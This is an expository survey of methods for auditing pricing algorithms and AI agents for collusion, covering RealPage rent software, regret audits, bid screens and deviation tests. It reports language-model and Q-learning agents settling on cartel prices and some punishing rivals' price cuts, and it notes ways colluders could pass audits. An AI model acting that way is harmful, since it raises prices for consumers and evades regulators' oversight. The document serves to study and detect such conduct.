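An auditor can avoid estimating the competitive price by looking at what happens when sellers start using pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did this for German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

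Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software in response to local market changes that would have affected its margin anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because those decisions are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

In a 2020 working paper on the study, Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would be a little over 2 cents.

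If the software had raised margins by cutting costs or forecasting demand better, the stations without competitors should have gained too. They didn't, so the software probably weakened competition, but the study can't show how. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as those in Calvano and colleagues' simulations did. Or they may have matched every cut within minutes, which would also make cutting prices pointless.

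### Rental software in the United States

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected data on which management companies used pricing software and on buildings' rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By February 2026, when they presented the work, RealPage had more than 80% of the market for this software. A company in that position could act as the hub of a cartel, with the landlords as its "spokes", a term used in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

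Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test to find out whether landlords were pricing jointly. A conduct test compares two accounts of how sellers behave. It starts from an estimate of demand and works out the markup that each account implies. Subtracting that markup from the actual price gives the cost the seller would have if the account were true. The better account is the one whose implied costs vary as real costs would. For example, the cost of running a building should not jump because a nearby competitor has bought the same software.

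The test favoured joint profit maximisation among landlords who used the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the resulting increase in markups at 25 dollars a month on each of 4.2 million units, or nearly 1.3 billion dollars a year. They also found that the software made rents more responsive to the market, lowering them in downturns and raising them in recoveries. Someone who looked only at a recovery could mistake the higher rents for collusion.

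Another complication is that buildings have a fixed number of flats. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol point out in a PYMNTS article that a landlord who lets a flat today gives up the chance of letting it for more later, so leaving flats empty can make sense even for a landlord acting alone. They also argue that fixed capacity can explain why the estimated markup is so small. When buildings are nearly full, a landlord has little room for tenants leaving a more expensive rival, so landlords gain less from coordinating.

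Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements in the litigation. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right.

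Ordinary price-fixing is illegal whatever its effects, but *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court chose to assess this case under the "rule of reason", which weighs a practice's actual effects on competition. Its reasons included that the landlords adopted the software at different times, did not rely on it completely and had no means of enforcing an agreement. The ruling matters for auditors because it makes estimates like Calder-Wang and Kim's central evidence.

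The federal government settled its own, separate case against RealPage. The Justice Department announced the terms in November, and a judge approved them the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, and any confidential data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The monitor can check compliance with most of these terms by examining the software and its data, without estimating a competitive rent.

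Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still pursuing its own antitrust claims. The District of Columbia is too, though Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date.

### Do prices rise with the number of adopters?

The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed a test for cases where competitors use the same pricing software. The test depends on whose profit the software maximises. Suppose a landlord makes 200 dollars a month on each of 100 flats, and raising the rent by 10 dollars would drive away six tenants. The landlord would gain 940 dollars from the tenants who stay and lose 1,200 from those who leave, so software that maximised only this landlord's profit would not raise the rent.

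Software that maximised its clients' joint profit would also count the profit from tenants who move to other clients' buildings. If two of the six did so, and those buildings also made 200 dollars a flat, the other clients would gain 400 dollars, and the rent increase would bring the group a net 140 dollars. As more landlords use the software, more of the departing tenants move to another client's building, so the software recommends higher rents. Prices that rise with the number of adopters are therefore a sign that the software is being used to carry out an agreement between landlords.

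This test requires records of prices and of who adopted the software and when. It doesn't require cost data as long as adoption leaves costs unchanged. The German results fit the pattern, although two stations that both adopted software may have used different programs.

The same pattern can appear without collusion if, for example, landlords adopt the software fastest in cities where rents are about to rise. The software may also forecast better as more landlords supply data, which would change rents without any agreement. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), sets out to separate the effect of information sharing from that of coordination in the RealPage data.

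### Calibrated regret

American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, so programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating may break no law. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a rule that would not depend on finding an agreement. Every seller that uses a pricing algorithm would have to show, from its own records, that it was making nearly as much immediate profit as it could in the conditions it faced. A colluding seller can't show this, because it gives up the immediate profit from cutting its price in order to avoid retaliation later.

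Suppose a seller charges 10 dollars and sells 50 units a day, and its own trials show that it would have sold 75 at 8 dollars. With zero costs, it makes 500 dollars a day and could have made 600, so its regret is 100 dollars a day. If each unit costs c dollars, the regret is 75(8 − c) − 50(10 − c), or 100 − 25c. The regret is zero when c is 4, because the 25 extra units would then add 100 dollars in costs, as much as they add in revenue.

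The general formula for calibrated regret is

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here T is the number of rounds, which may be days or single customers, p_t is the price in round t, and x_t(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ maps each price to a new price or to itself, as in "charge 8 whenever you charged 10, and leave 12 alone". The regret is the average gain per round from the best such rule.

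A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but it misses some collusion. In a variation on the two-seller example, the first seller can recognise customers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 30 dollars and everyone else 66, which is also its rival's price. This earns it about 17.8 dollars per potential customer, while the best single price would earn 17.7, so the simpler measure shows no sign of collusion. But the seller would earn 19.1 dollars if it charged 60 whenever it now charges 66, and calibrated regret captures that difference.

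### What the seller must record, and when it passes

In each round the seller records its price, its sales and the probability that its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The choice of price has to be partly random, because if the seller tried $8 only on slow days, its trials would understate how much it could sell at that price.

The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged. If the seller charged 8 dollars on a randomly chosen tenth of days and sold 75 units on each, the auditor multiplies those sales by ten and counts zero for the other days. The average over all days is then 75, the correct figure, but the estimate is noisy because it comes from only a tenth of the days.

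The regulator sets a target for regret, r, and a range of plausible costs. The auditor estimates the seller's regret at the cost in that range that makes it lowest, then adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than 2r. With a target of 40 dollars a day and costs known to be zero, the seller in the example fails, because its estimated regret of 100 dollars is above the limit of 80. If its costs could be anywhere from 0 to 3 dollars, its estimated regret drops to 25, and it passes as long as the margin of error is no more than 55.

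Too little data makes the margin larger, so it counts against the seller. This unusually puts the burden of proof on the seller. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that good pricing algorithms can collect the necessary data at little cost. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard way to convert simpler learning algorithms into ones whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero.

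The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^2$$

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, α is the acceptable error rate, ε is the margin of error per potential customer, and π_min is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of rounds, and halving π_min nearly does.

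Suppose the seller in the example has 100 potential customers a day and only two possible prices, and charges 8 dollars in one round in ten. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 50 cents per potential customer (50 dollars a day), the formula gives about two million rounds. That would take more than 5,000 years for a shop that changed its price once a day, but perhaps only days for an online marketplace that drew a new price for every visitor. With ten possible prices, the rarest of which the seller tries 1% of the time, the formula gives nearly seven billion rounds. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so less data may often be enough.

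### Assuming the worst about untried prices

The original audit works only if the seller's algorithm gives every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. But many honest sellers rule some prices out. For example, a shop may always charge 2.99 and never 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore computes the highest regret compatible with the data.

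Suppose the seller in the example could also charge 9 dollars but has never tried it. It would presumably sell no more than the 75 units it sells at 8 dollars. The auditor assumes it would sell all 75, for 675 dollars, which raises the seller's regret from 100 to 175. If the seller then tries 9 dollars and sells 60 units, the auditor uses that figure instead and the regret returns to 100. A seller can therefore leave some prices untried without automatically failing, but its regret must be low even under the assumptions least favourable to it. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this one and still reliably fail sellers with lasting regret.

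The refined audit can still pass colluding sellers when the auditor doesn't know their costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning programs that had settled on prices above the competitive level. The audit measured high regret when given a narrow range of possible costs. It measured little regret when given a wide range, because the prices would have been reasonable for a seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that software from outside vendors could log the costs its users enter.

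Honest sellers can also fail the test. A seller that never looks for a better price will have high regret, and so will one that charges too little. If a seller could sell 75 units a day at 8 dollars or 70 at 10, charging 8 would give it a regret of at least 100 dollars a day, even though customers benefit. An auditor should therefore check whether the better price was higher or lower than the actual one.

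The audit also treats each round separately and assumes that costs stay the same. These assumptions fit a website selling downloads better than a landlord, whose decision to let a flat today affects what is available next month.

### Bids that make no sense at any cost

Public contracts allow a similar test with much less data. In a procurement auction, firms bid for work and the lowest bid wins. Public buyers often keep the losing bids, so an auditor can see whether a slightly higher bid would still have won, and the seller doesn't need to run any trials.

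Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found that Japanese auctions often had suspiciously few losing bids close to the winning one. One possible reason is that the cartel members who agreed to lose were bidding well above the chosen winner to avoid winning by accident. The winner could then have bid higher and still won, which is odd for a firm trying to maximise its own profit.

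Suppose a firm bids 100 in every auction and wins 30% of them, and bidding 102 would have reduced its win rate only to 29.9%. If the work costs the firm c, bidding 102 would have changed its average profit per auction from 0.30(100 − c) to 0.299(102 − c), a gain of 0.498 + 0.001c. The gain is positive for every possible cost, so no cost can explain why the firm bid 100. If bidding 102 would instead have reduced its win rate to 28%, then 100 was the better bid for any cost below 72, and the firm passes the test.

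Chassang and colleagues designed their screens so that competitive firms pass, apart from sampling error, whatever their costs and whatever they know about their rivals. Hartline and colleagues note that these costs may even differ from one auction to the next. A regulator can therefore run the screens on every public contract without accusing many honest firms. But some cartels pass too. A cartel that knows about the screen can have its losing members bid closer to the winner, although that makes it easier for one of them to win by mistake or to cheat on the others.

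### Rules that could bar honest algorithms

Some lawmakers want to restrict pricing algorithms directly. San Francisco banned setting rents with algorithms in 2024, and a 2025 US Senate bill targets communication between algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that rules like these can bar algorithms that compete honestly. They prove that in some markets, if an algorithm learns well enough to have no calibrated regret and its rival adjusts gradually, the algorithm's choices will come to reflect useful information about the rival. This happens even if the algorithm sees only its own payoffs.

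The paper illustrates the argument with a program that repeatedly chooses among three actions. The first action earns the most in the first half of the rounds, the second earns the most in the second half, and the third always earns nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, a program with no calibrated regret earns at least 250, while sticking to any one action earns at most zero. The program does better because it reacts to the conditions it faces, as a competing seller should. A rule against any implicit exchange of information between rival programs would forbid such reactions.

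Hartline and colleagues accept that their worst case may not be typical. They favour closer scrutiny of shared vendors, and their argument doesn't show that regulators should let landlords pool confidential data. They also recommend tests on sellers' own data and legal protection for algorithms that pass, so their argument isn't an objection to regret audits.

It is more of a problem for the collusion index. The same proof shows that in some markets these programs don't settle at a Nash equilibrium, even on average. Honest programs could then score above zero simply because they never reach the equilibrium that the index uses as its competitive baseline.

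### Copies of one model that bid alike

A regret audit examines one firm at a time, so it can miss harm caused by correlation between firms' decisions. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* finds that such harm can arise without any agreement when rivals use the same language model. Suppose two firms in an auction each bid anything from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The seller gets 67 on average if the firms bid independently but only 50 if they always bid the same amount, even though each firm's own record looks the same in both cases.

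The researchers set up 60 bidding agents, using 20 language models with three different prompts each, and removed the part of each bid explained by the order's visible features. The correlation between what remained of the bids was 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) for agents that used the same model, and close to zero for agents that used different models. The same-model correlation is weak, and would cost a seller far less than identical bids would.

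Such collusion would also be very hard to detect. In 24 days of real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, many pairs of bidders already had correlated bids for ordinary reasons. To keep false positives at 5%, a screen would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. The paper argues that regret audits would also miss the collusion, because honest bids are noisy enough to have just as much regret, but it proves only part of this claim.

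It therefore proposes that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market rather than try to tell conspiracies from innocent similarity. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. Four bidders with equal shares give an index of 0.25, but if one operator runs two of them, the index should be 0.375. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and grouping them by operator raised the index by 247.5%. Also grouping bidders that behaved alike brought the total increase to 324.5%.

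Counting operators is fairly easy if bidders must disclose who runs them, but it is less clear how to count separate firms that use the same model. At a correlation of only 0.053, counting those firms as one decision-maker would greatly overstate market concentration.

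## Forcing a deviation to see how the system responds

An auditor can test for collusion by forcing one seller to cut its price briefly and measuring how the others respond. A cartel lasts only if a member that cuts its price can expect the others to respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. When this threat works, nobody cuts, so price records show only a steady high price and not how sellers would respond to a cut.

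### Three causes of the same high price

Suppose two sellers charge $2 for something that costs them $1, when the competitive price would be about $1.47. They may be enforcing a cartel, in which each would respond to the other's price cut by cutting its own price. They may each have a habit, such as doubling the cost, that they would keep whatever the other did. Or their programs may have wrongly learned from a few bad days that lower prices lose money.

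Customers pay the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. To break up an enforced cartel, an authority has to stop the retaliation, for instance by restricting how the programs may react to each other's prices. With a habit or a learning error, a seller that undercut its rival would win customers without facing retaliation, so each operator could profit from correcting its own program. A new prompt or model may change a habit, while a learning error calls for a better training method.

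Language models can miss the competitive price without any collusion. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) had models trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers and trade when the offers meet. The competitive price was $2.00. Human traders in a 1962 experiment averaged $2.03 in the fifth round, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged $2.13, Gemini 3.1 Pro $2.24 and the full-sized GPT-5.4 $1.82. Struski and colleagues conclude that prices above the competitive level can't be cleanly attributed to collusion if the models would have missed that level without colluding.

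### Programs that learned to punish, and programs that learned badly

Modern research on this question largely starts from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They had two Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly, each remembering only the last pair of prices. The programs settled above the competitive price, and when one cut its price, the other responded with low prices that gradually rose again. Nobody had told them to do this. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment, one program answered the other's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first cut lost money.

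It is less clear whether this is punishment in the usual sense. Tran and Yu also forced one program to raise its price for a period. Its rival, which stood to gain customers, cut its price by 1.26 times the rise. The programs therefore reacted to any departure from the usual prices, not to undercutting in particular. Tran and Yu still count this as enforcement because they define enforcement by its effect, which is that the rival responds strongly and the price cut is unprofitable.

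Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs in a simulated financial market reached collusive profits in two ways, where colluding means trading less aggressively on private information. Goldstein explains that the way they did so depends on the amount of random trading. When there was little, the programs held back because they had learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot, they held back because they had abandoned aggressive orders after some bad experiences, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call over-pruning. Between these extremes, the programs did not reach collusive profits.

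Over-pruning follows from the Q-learning formula. Suppose a program correctly values a large order at 10 dollars and a small one at 9. An unlucky price swing then causes a 10-dollar loss on a large order. If new experience has a weight of 0.15 and we ignore future rewards, the program's estimate for the large order falls to 10 + 0.15 × (−10 − 10), or 7 dollars. The program now values the small order more, so it rarely places the large orders whose results would correct its estimate. Price swings affect the profit on large orders most, so the program is more likely to abandon those.

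Tran and Yu confirmed that the programs were not punishing deviations in a noisy version of this market. When they made one program trade more aggressively, its rival did not react, and the deviation gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the program's estimates for orders it had not placed, using what those orders would have earned. The evidence for punishment in the quiet market is weaker, because rivals responded to the deviation but not enough to make it unprofitable.

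Similar errors arise in pricing. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes simple learning programs that drift into cycles of cooperation even though they can't learn strategies of reward and punishment. The cooperation disappears if the programs explore carefully or model what their other actions would have earned. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), sellers' programs also reach high prices without the threat of punishment, and whether they do depends strongly on how much randomness their learning rules contain.

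Goldstein points out that collusive trading makes markets less liquid and prices less informative whichever mechanism produces it, which is a good reason for regulators to care about both mechanisms. But a regulator that treated over-pruning as a conspiracy would look for evidence that doesn't exist and might overlook a fairly simple technical fix.

### Why following a rival's price isn't proof

Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning does. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level under both prompts tested. The prompt that repeated the importance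 of profit led to near-monopoly profits, while the other, which mentioned that lower prices sell more, led to lower prices.

Fish and colleagues found that the agents tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases, with the effect fading over several periods. A scheme of punishments and rewards would produce this pattern, but an honest competitor also follows its rival's price to some extent, because a cheaper rival makes it worth charging less. When Tran and Yu ran the same analysis on an open-weight model told to consider only the current period, the link between prices was twice as strong as for GPT-4. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to punish anyone, so the link can't be proof of punishment.

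### The paired deviation test

Tran and Yu avoid this problem by cloning a running market. They force one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, let both markets continue with the same random draws, and compare the rival's prices in the two markets.

In one example, sellers A and B both charge $1.81, and the auditor makes A cut its price by 10%, to $1.63, in a copy of the market. If B charges $1.63 in the copy's next period but $1.81 in the untouched market, it has fully matched A's 18-cent cut, a response of 1 per unit.

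The market's demand formula shows why this deters A. The share of potential customers who buy from A is

$$q_A = \frac{e^{(2-p_A)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_A)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_B)/0.25} + 1}$$

where p_A and p_B are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator represents people who buy from neither. Each unit costs 1 dollar. The table gives A's profit per 100 potential customers if B matches the cut for one period and A goes back to its old price.

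| Period | Prices in the untouched market | Prices in the copy | A's profit, untouched | A's profit, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1.81, B 1.81 | A 1.63, B 1.81 | $32.8 | $36.7 |
| 2 | A 1.81, B 1.81 | A 1.81, B 1.63 | $32.8 | $23.0 |

A gains 3.9 dollars in the first period and loses 9.8 in the second, so the cut loses money overall. If B had ignored the cut, A would have kept the 3.9 dollars.

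A seller that simply maximised its current profit would also lower its price, to about 1.73. This response of 0.43 per unit would leave A roughly where it started. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response clearly larger than an honest competitor's. They also check that the cut is unprofitable, but give this less weight because the deviator's later prices also affect its profit.

### Placebos, changes of scale and known punishers

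One of the audit's three kinds of control is the placebo, an agent that cannot collude, such as a trader with no rival or a seller told that only the current period's profit counts. If a placebo produces the same high price as the agent under investigation, the price is poor evidence of collusion.

Auditors can change the scale of a market to test whether a model adapts its strategy or repeats a habit. Multiplying every cost and customer valuation by ten, as if the currency had changed, should multiply the prices of any sensible strategy by ten, whether it is competitive or collusive. Tran and Yu trained one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against copies of itself, and it learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents. It appeared to compete well, because the competitive markup was 47 cents. When they multiplied the scale by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73 dollars, but the model still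 added 50 cents. For traders, they changed the volume of random trading. Several models barely adjusted their orders, so the same pair looked fiercely competitive when there was little random trading and more restrained than a cartel when there was a lot.

Running the test on systems known to punish deviations shows whether it can detect punishment. It detected the Q-learning programs described above and a language model told to hold the monopoly price and punish any cut, whose response was 1.72 per unit. But it failed to detect traders told to punish when they could see only the market's total orders, because random trading set off their punishments at the wrong times. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against punishment in markets where participants can't see each other's actions clearly.

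### Two pairs with the same profits

Two agents that Tran and Yu trained from the same small model demonstrate the test most clearly. One played against a program that copied the agent's last price. The program therefore matched any cut one period later, and the agent learned to keep its price high. The other played against a program that charged the monopoly price but cheated by cutting it by 10–25% in about half the periods. Only a costly price war would have stopped the cheating, but the agent learned to match the cuts instead of starting one.

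Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut.

| | Trained against the copier | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price (cost 1.00) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Rival's response per unit of the cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |
| Training runs with this result | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

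An auditor who looked only at prices and profits couldn't tell these pairs apart. In the first pair, each seller could have gained by undercutting the other. In the second, the sellers were enforcing a cartel, even though their training had rewarded them only for exploiting a cheater. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the test also correctly identified the enforcer.

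The second result is fragile because the sample is small, with four successes in nine runs, and two of those four passed only narrowly. In three other runs the copies matched the cut, but it was still profitable, and in the last two the copies' prices fell far below the cartel level. Even in the first successful run, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, while a cut of 20% lost a lot of money. The experiment shows that identical profits can come from different strategies, but it provides little evidence of how often training produces enforcers.

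### What language models wrote and what they did

Most models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train showed no sign of punishing a deviation. Of nine such models in the pricing market, only GPT-5.2 appeared to punish. In the trading market, two of 140 tests showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce.

In Tran and Yu's sessions, GPT-5.2 fully matched a 10% price cut, but only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their finding of high prices holds for GPT-5.2. The two results are hard to compare, partly because Tran and Yu's sessions lasted 100 periods instead of 300, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

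The punishment also depended on a single sentence of the prompt. Tran and Yu restored one of the cartel-like sessions with the same prices and notes, but told the model that only the current period's profit counted. The notes still contained a plan to match price cuts, yet the response fell to 0.40 per unit, about the same as an honest competitor's. An operator could apparently end this enforcement by rewording an instruction, so the remedy is less clear-cut than the distinction between cartels and habits suggests.

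Agents often wrote about price wars without waging them. GPT-5.2 mentioned a price war or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and the open-weight models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Tran and Yu let one model's traders exchange messages, the traders proposed acting together in 79–84% of the relevant messages. None of these messages contained a threat against a trader who deviated, and no trader responded to the forced deviations.

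The writing still affects prices. Fish and colleagues reset their market to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as a warning against drastic price drops. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can keep its price high to avoid a war that its rival would never have started. An auditor who finds a written threat in a reasoning trace should therefore run a deviation test to see whether the agent carries it out.

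### Mapping a frozen pricing program

A deviation test examines one deviation at a time. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, by Eschenbaum and Meylahn, covers all of them by mapping how two frozen programs respond to every pair of prices. Each pair is a state, which leads to the pair the programs would charge next. From any starting state, the market eventually settles into a single state or a repeating cycle of states.

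With two sellers and three possible prices (low, middle and high), there are nine states, one for each pair of prices. In a simple competitive market, all nine lead directly to "both low". In a simple cartel, "both high" leads back to itself, "both low" leads to "both high", and the other seven states lead to "both low". If a seller deviates from the high price, both prices therefore drop to low as punishment before returning to high.

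The auditor can detect this pattern without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high. One measure counts the states whose route back runs through the busiest intermediate state, which is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the cartel. Another counts the states that lead directly to the final state, which is 9 in the competitive example and 2 in the cartel.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn correlated these measures with the collusion index, first in all 101 equilibria of the three-price market and then in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen prices. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect match.

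| Measure | Correlation in the 101 equilibria | Correlation in the 1,800 trained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| States routed through the busiest intermediate state | +0.94 | +0.67 |
| States leading directly to the final one | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Average number of steps to the final one | +0.87 | +0.57 |

The first two measures also worked reasonably well with another learning algorithm and with programs paired with unfamiliar rivals. But a correlation of 0.67 means the measure accounts for less than half of the variation in the index. No established threshold separates guilty from innocent programs, and a bottleneck in the map may have an innocent cause, such as an arbitrary response to a situation the program rarely met in training. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore recommend the method as a screen to help investigators decide where to look.

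The measures also miss cartels that punish permanently. Suppose both sellers charge the high price, and any cut makes both charge the low price forever. No route then leads back to "both high", so that state is cut off from the rest of the map. The measures describe only the largest connected part, where prices always end up low, so the cartel looks competitive. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive were cartels of this kind. Programs trained by Q-learning rarely behaved this way. An auditor who knows the sellers' current prices could catch such a cartel by looking up what would follow a cut from those prices.

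The size of the map is another obstacle. Two sellers with fifteen prices and a memory of one period have 225 states, but three sellers with a memory of two periods have more than 11 million. The method also assumes that a program always gives the same answer in the same state. A deviation test therefore better suits a language model that reads a long history and answers partly at random.

### When the market can't be copied

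Both methods need access that auditors of deployed systems often lack. An operator can copy its own pricing program, but not its rivals' programs or its customers. The operator may still face pressure to test what it can. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

One of the two substitutes Tran and Yu suggest is to test the program in a sandbox, an artificial replica of the market. The result is only as good as the replica, because a program may behave differently when its rivals or the recent history change. In one experiment, they made an agent start price wars during training until it did so by itself. One of the resulting agents answered a 20% cut with a war in period 3 but merely matched the same cut in period 51, so an auditor who tested only the later period would have missed the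 war.

The other substitute is to force deviations in some real markets and compare them with similar markets left alone. A petrol chain might cut its prices in ten towns while the auditor compares its rivals' prices there with those in ten similar towns. This shows how the real sellers behave, but no two towns are identical, so the estimates would be less precise than those from exact copies. The auditor would also have to estimate how far an honest competitor would follow the cut. Tran and Yu could calculate this because they knew the demand formula, but a real auditor would again need information about costs and demand.

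A one-period price cut can also draw no response from a cartel that punishes only large or persistent deviations. Auditors are less likely to miss such a cartel if they try cuts of different sizes and lengths, but each extra test in a real market costs somebody money.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to real industries. In the pricing experiments, two sellers faced stable costs and demand and could see each other's prices exactly. The trading market had no order book or inventories. With more sellers and changing costs, a rival's response would be harder to tell apart from ordinary price movements, and punishment might be harder to sustain.

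## How a bidder can test an ad auction from outside

An advertiser can test whether an ad auctioneer follows its announced rule by changing its own bids and observing the results. This experiment is similar to forcing a price cut in a real market, but less expensive. A large advertiser bids in thousands of auctions a day and can change its bids whenever it likes. The test matters because the auctioneer usually earns more when advertisers pay more, and advertisers can't see each other's bids.

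### How the rule determines the best bid

Many websites auction each impression, or chance to show someone an ad, while the page loads. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose an impression is worth 3 dollars to an advertiser, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 dollars. Under the second-price rule, the advertiser's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Its best bid is 3 dollars, which wins every impression that costs less than that, for an average gain of 1.13 dollars per auction. Under the first-price rule, a bid of 3 dollars gains nothing because the advertiser pays the impression's full value. Its best bid is 1.50 dollars, for an average gain of 0.56 dollars per auction.

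A second-price auction, unlike a first-price auction, is incentive compatible, meaning that no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than its true value. Wilson (2018) points out in *Questioning Second-Price Auctions in Ad Tech* that this property gives ad exchanges a short-sighted reason to announce second-price auctions and then charge more than the second price. Bidders who don't know the real rule bid too much. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) found in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* that prices jumped immediately after publishers switched from second-price to first-price auctions, presumably because many advertisers hadn't yet lowered their bids.

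Sellers often set a minimum, called a reserve price. If the reserve is 1 dollar and the runner-up bids 0.60, the winner pays 1 dollar. A reserve that the seller fixes in advance works like one more rival bid, so bidding one's true value is still best. But the seller applies a soft reserve after seeing the bids. If the seller sees a winning bid of 3 dollars and sets the reserve at 2.70, the winner would have done better to bid less.

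Search engines sell several slots on a page at once, often by a generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the next, and so on, and each winner pays the bid just below their own for each click. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) showed that, unlike an ordinary second-price auction, this one isn't incentive compatible when there are several slots, so a bidder can sometimes gain by bidding less than a click is worth to them. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks and the next slot 90, a click is worth 10 dollars to you, and your rivals bid 8 and 2. If you bid 10, you get the top slot and gain 100 × (10 − 8), or 200 dollars, but if you bid 5, you get the lower slot and gain 90 × (10 − 2), or 720 dollars.

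The search engine has promised only that your price per click depends on the bid below yours. An auditor who tested this auction for incentive compatibility would report a violation even if the search engine had kept that promise. The auditor should instead check whether your price stays the same when you raise your bid without changing slots.

### What a small rise in the bid should cost

Suppose an advertiser wins 1,000 clicks when it bids $2.00 and 1,005 when it bids $2.02. If the auction is incentive compatible, the advertiser can work out what the five extra clicks should cost without seeing any other bids.

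For an advertiser that values a click at exactly 2.00, raising the bid to 2.02 must not be profitable, so the extra clicks must cost at least 2.00 each. For an advertiser that values a click at 2.02, lowering the bid to 2.00 must not be profitable either, so they can cost at most 2.02 each. In general, if a rise in the bid from b to b′ brings Δx more clicks and raises total spending by Δp, then

$$b\,\Delta x \;\le\; \Delta p \;\le\; b'\,\Delta x$$

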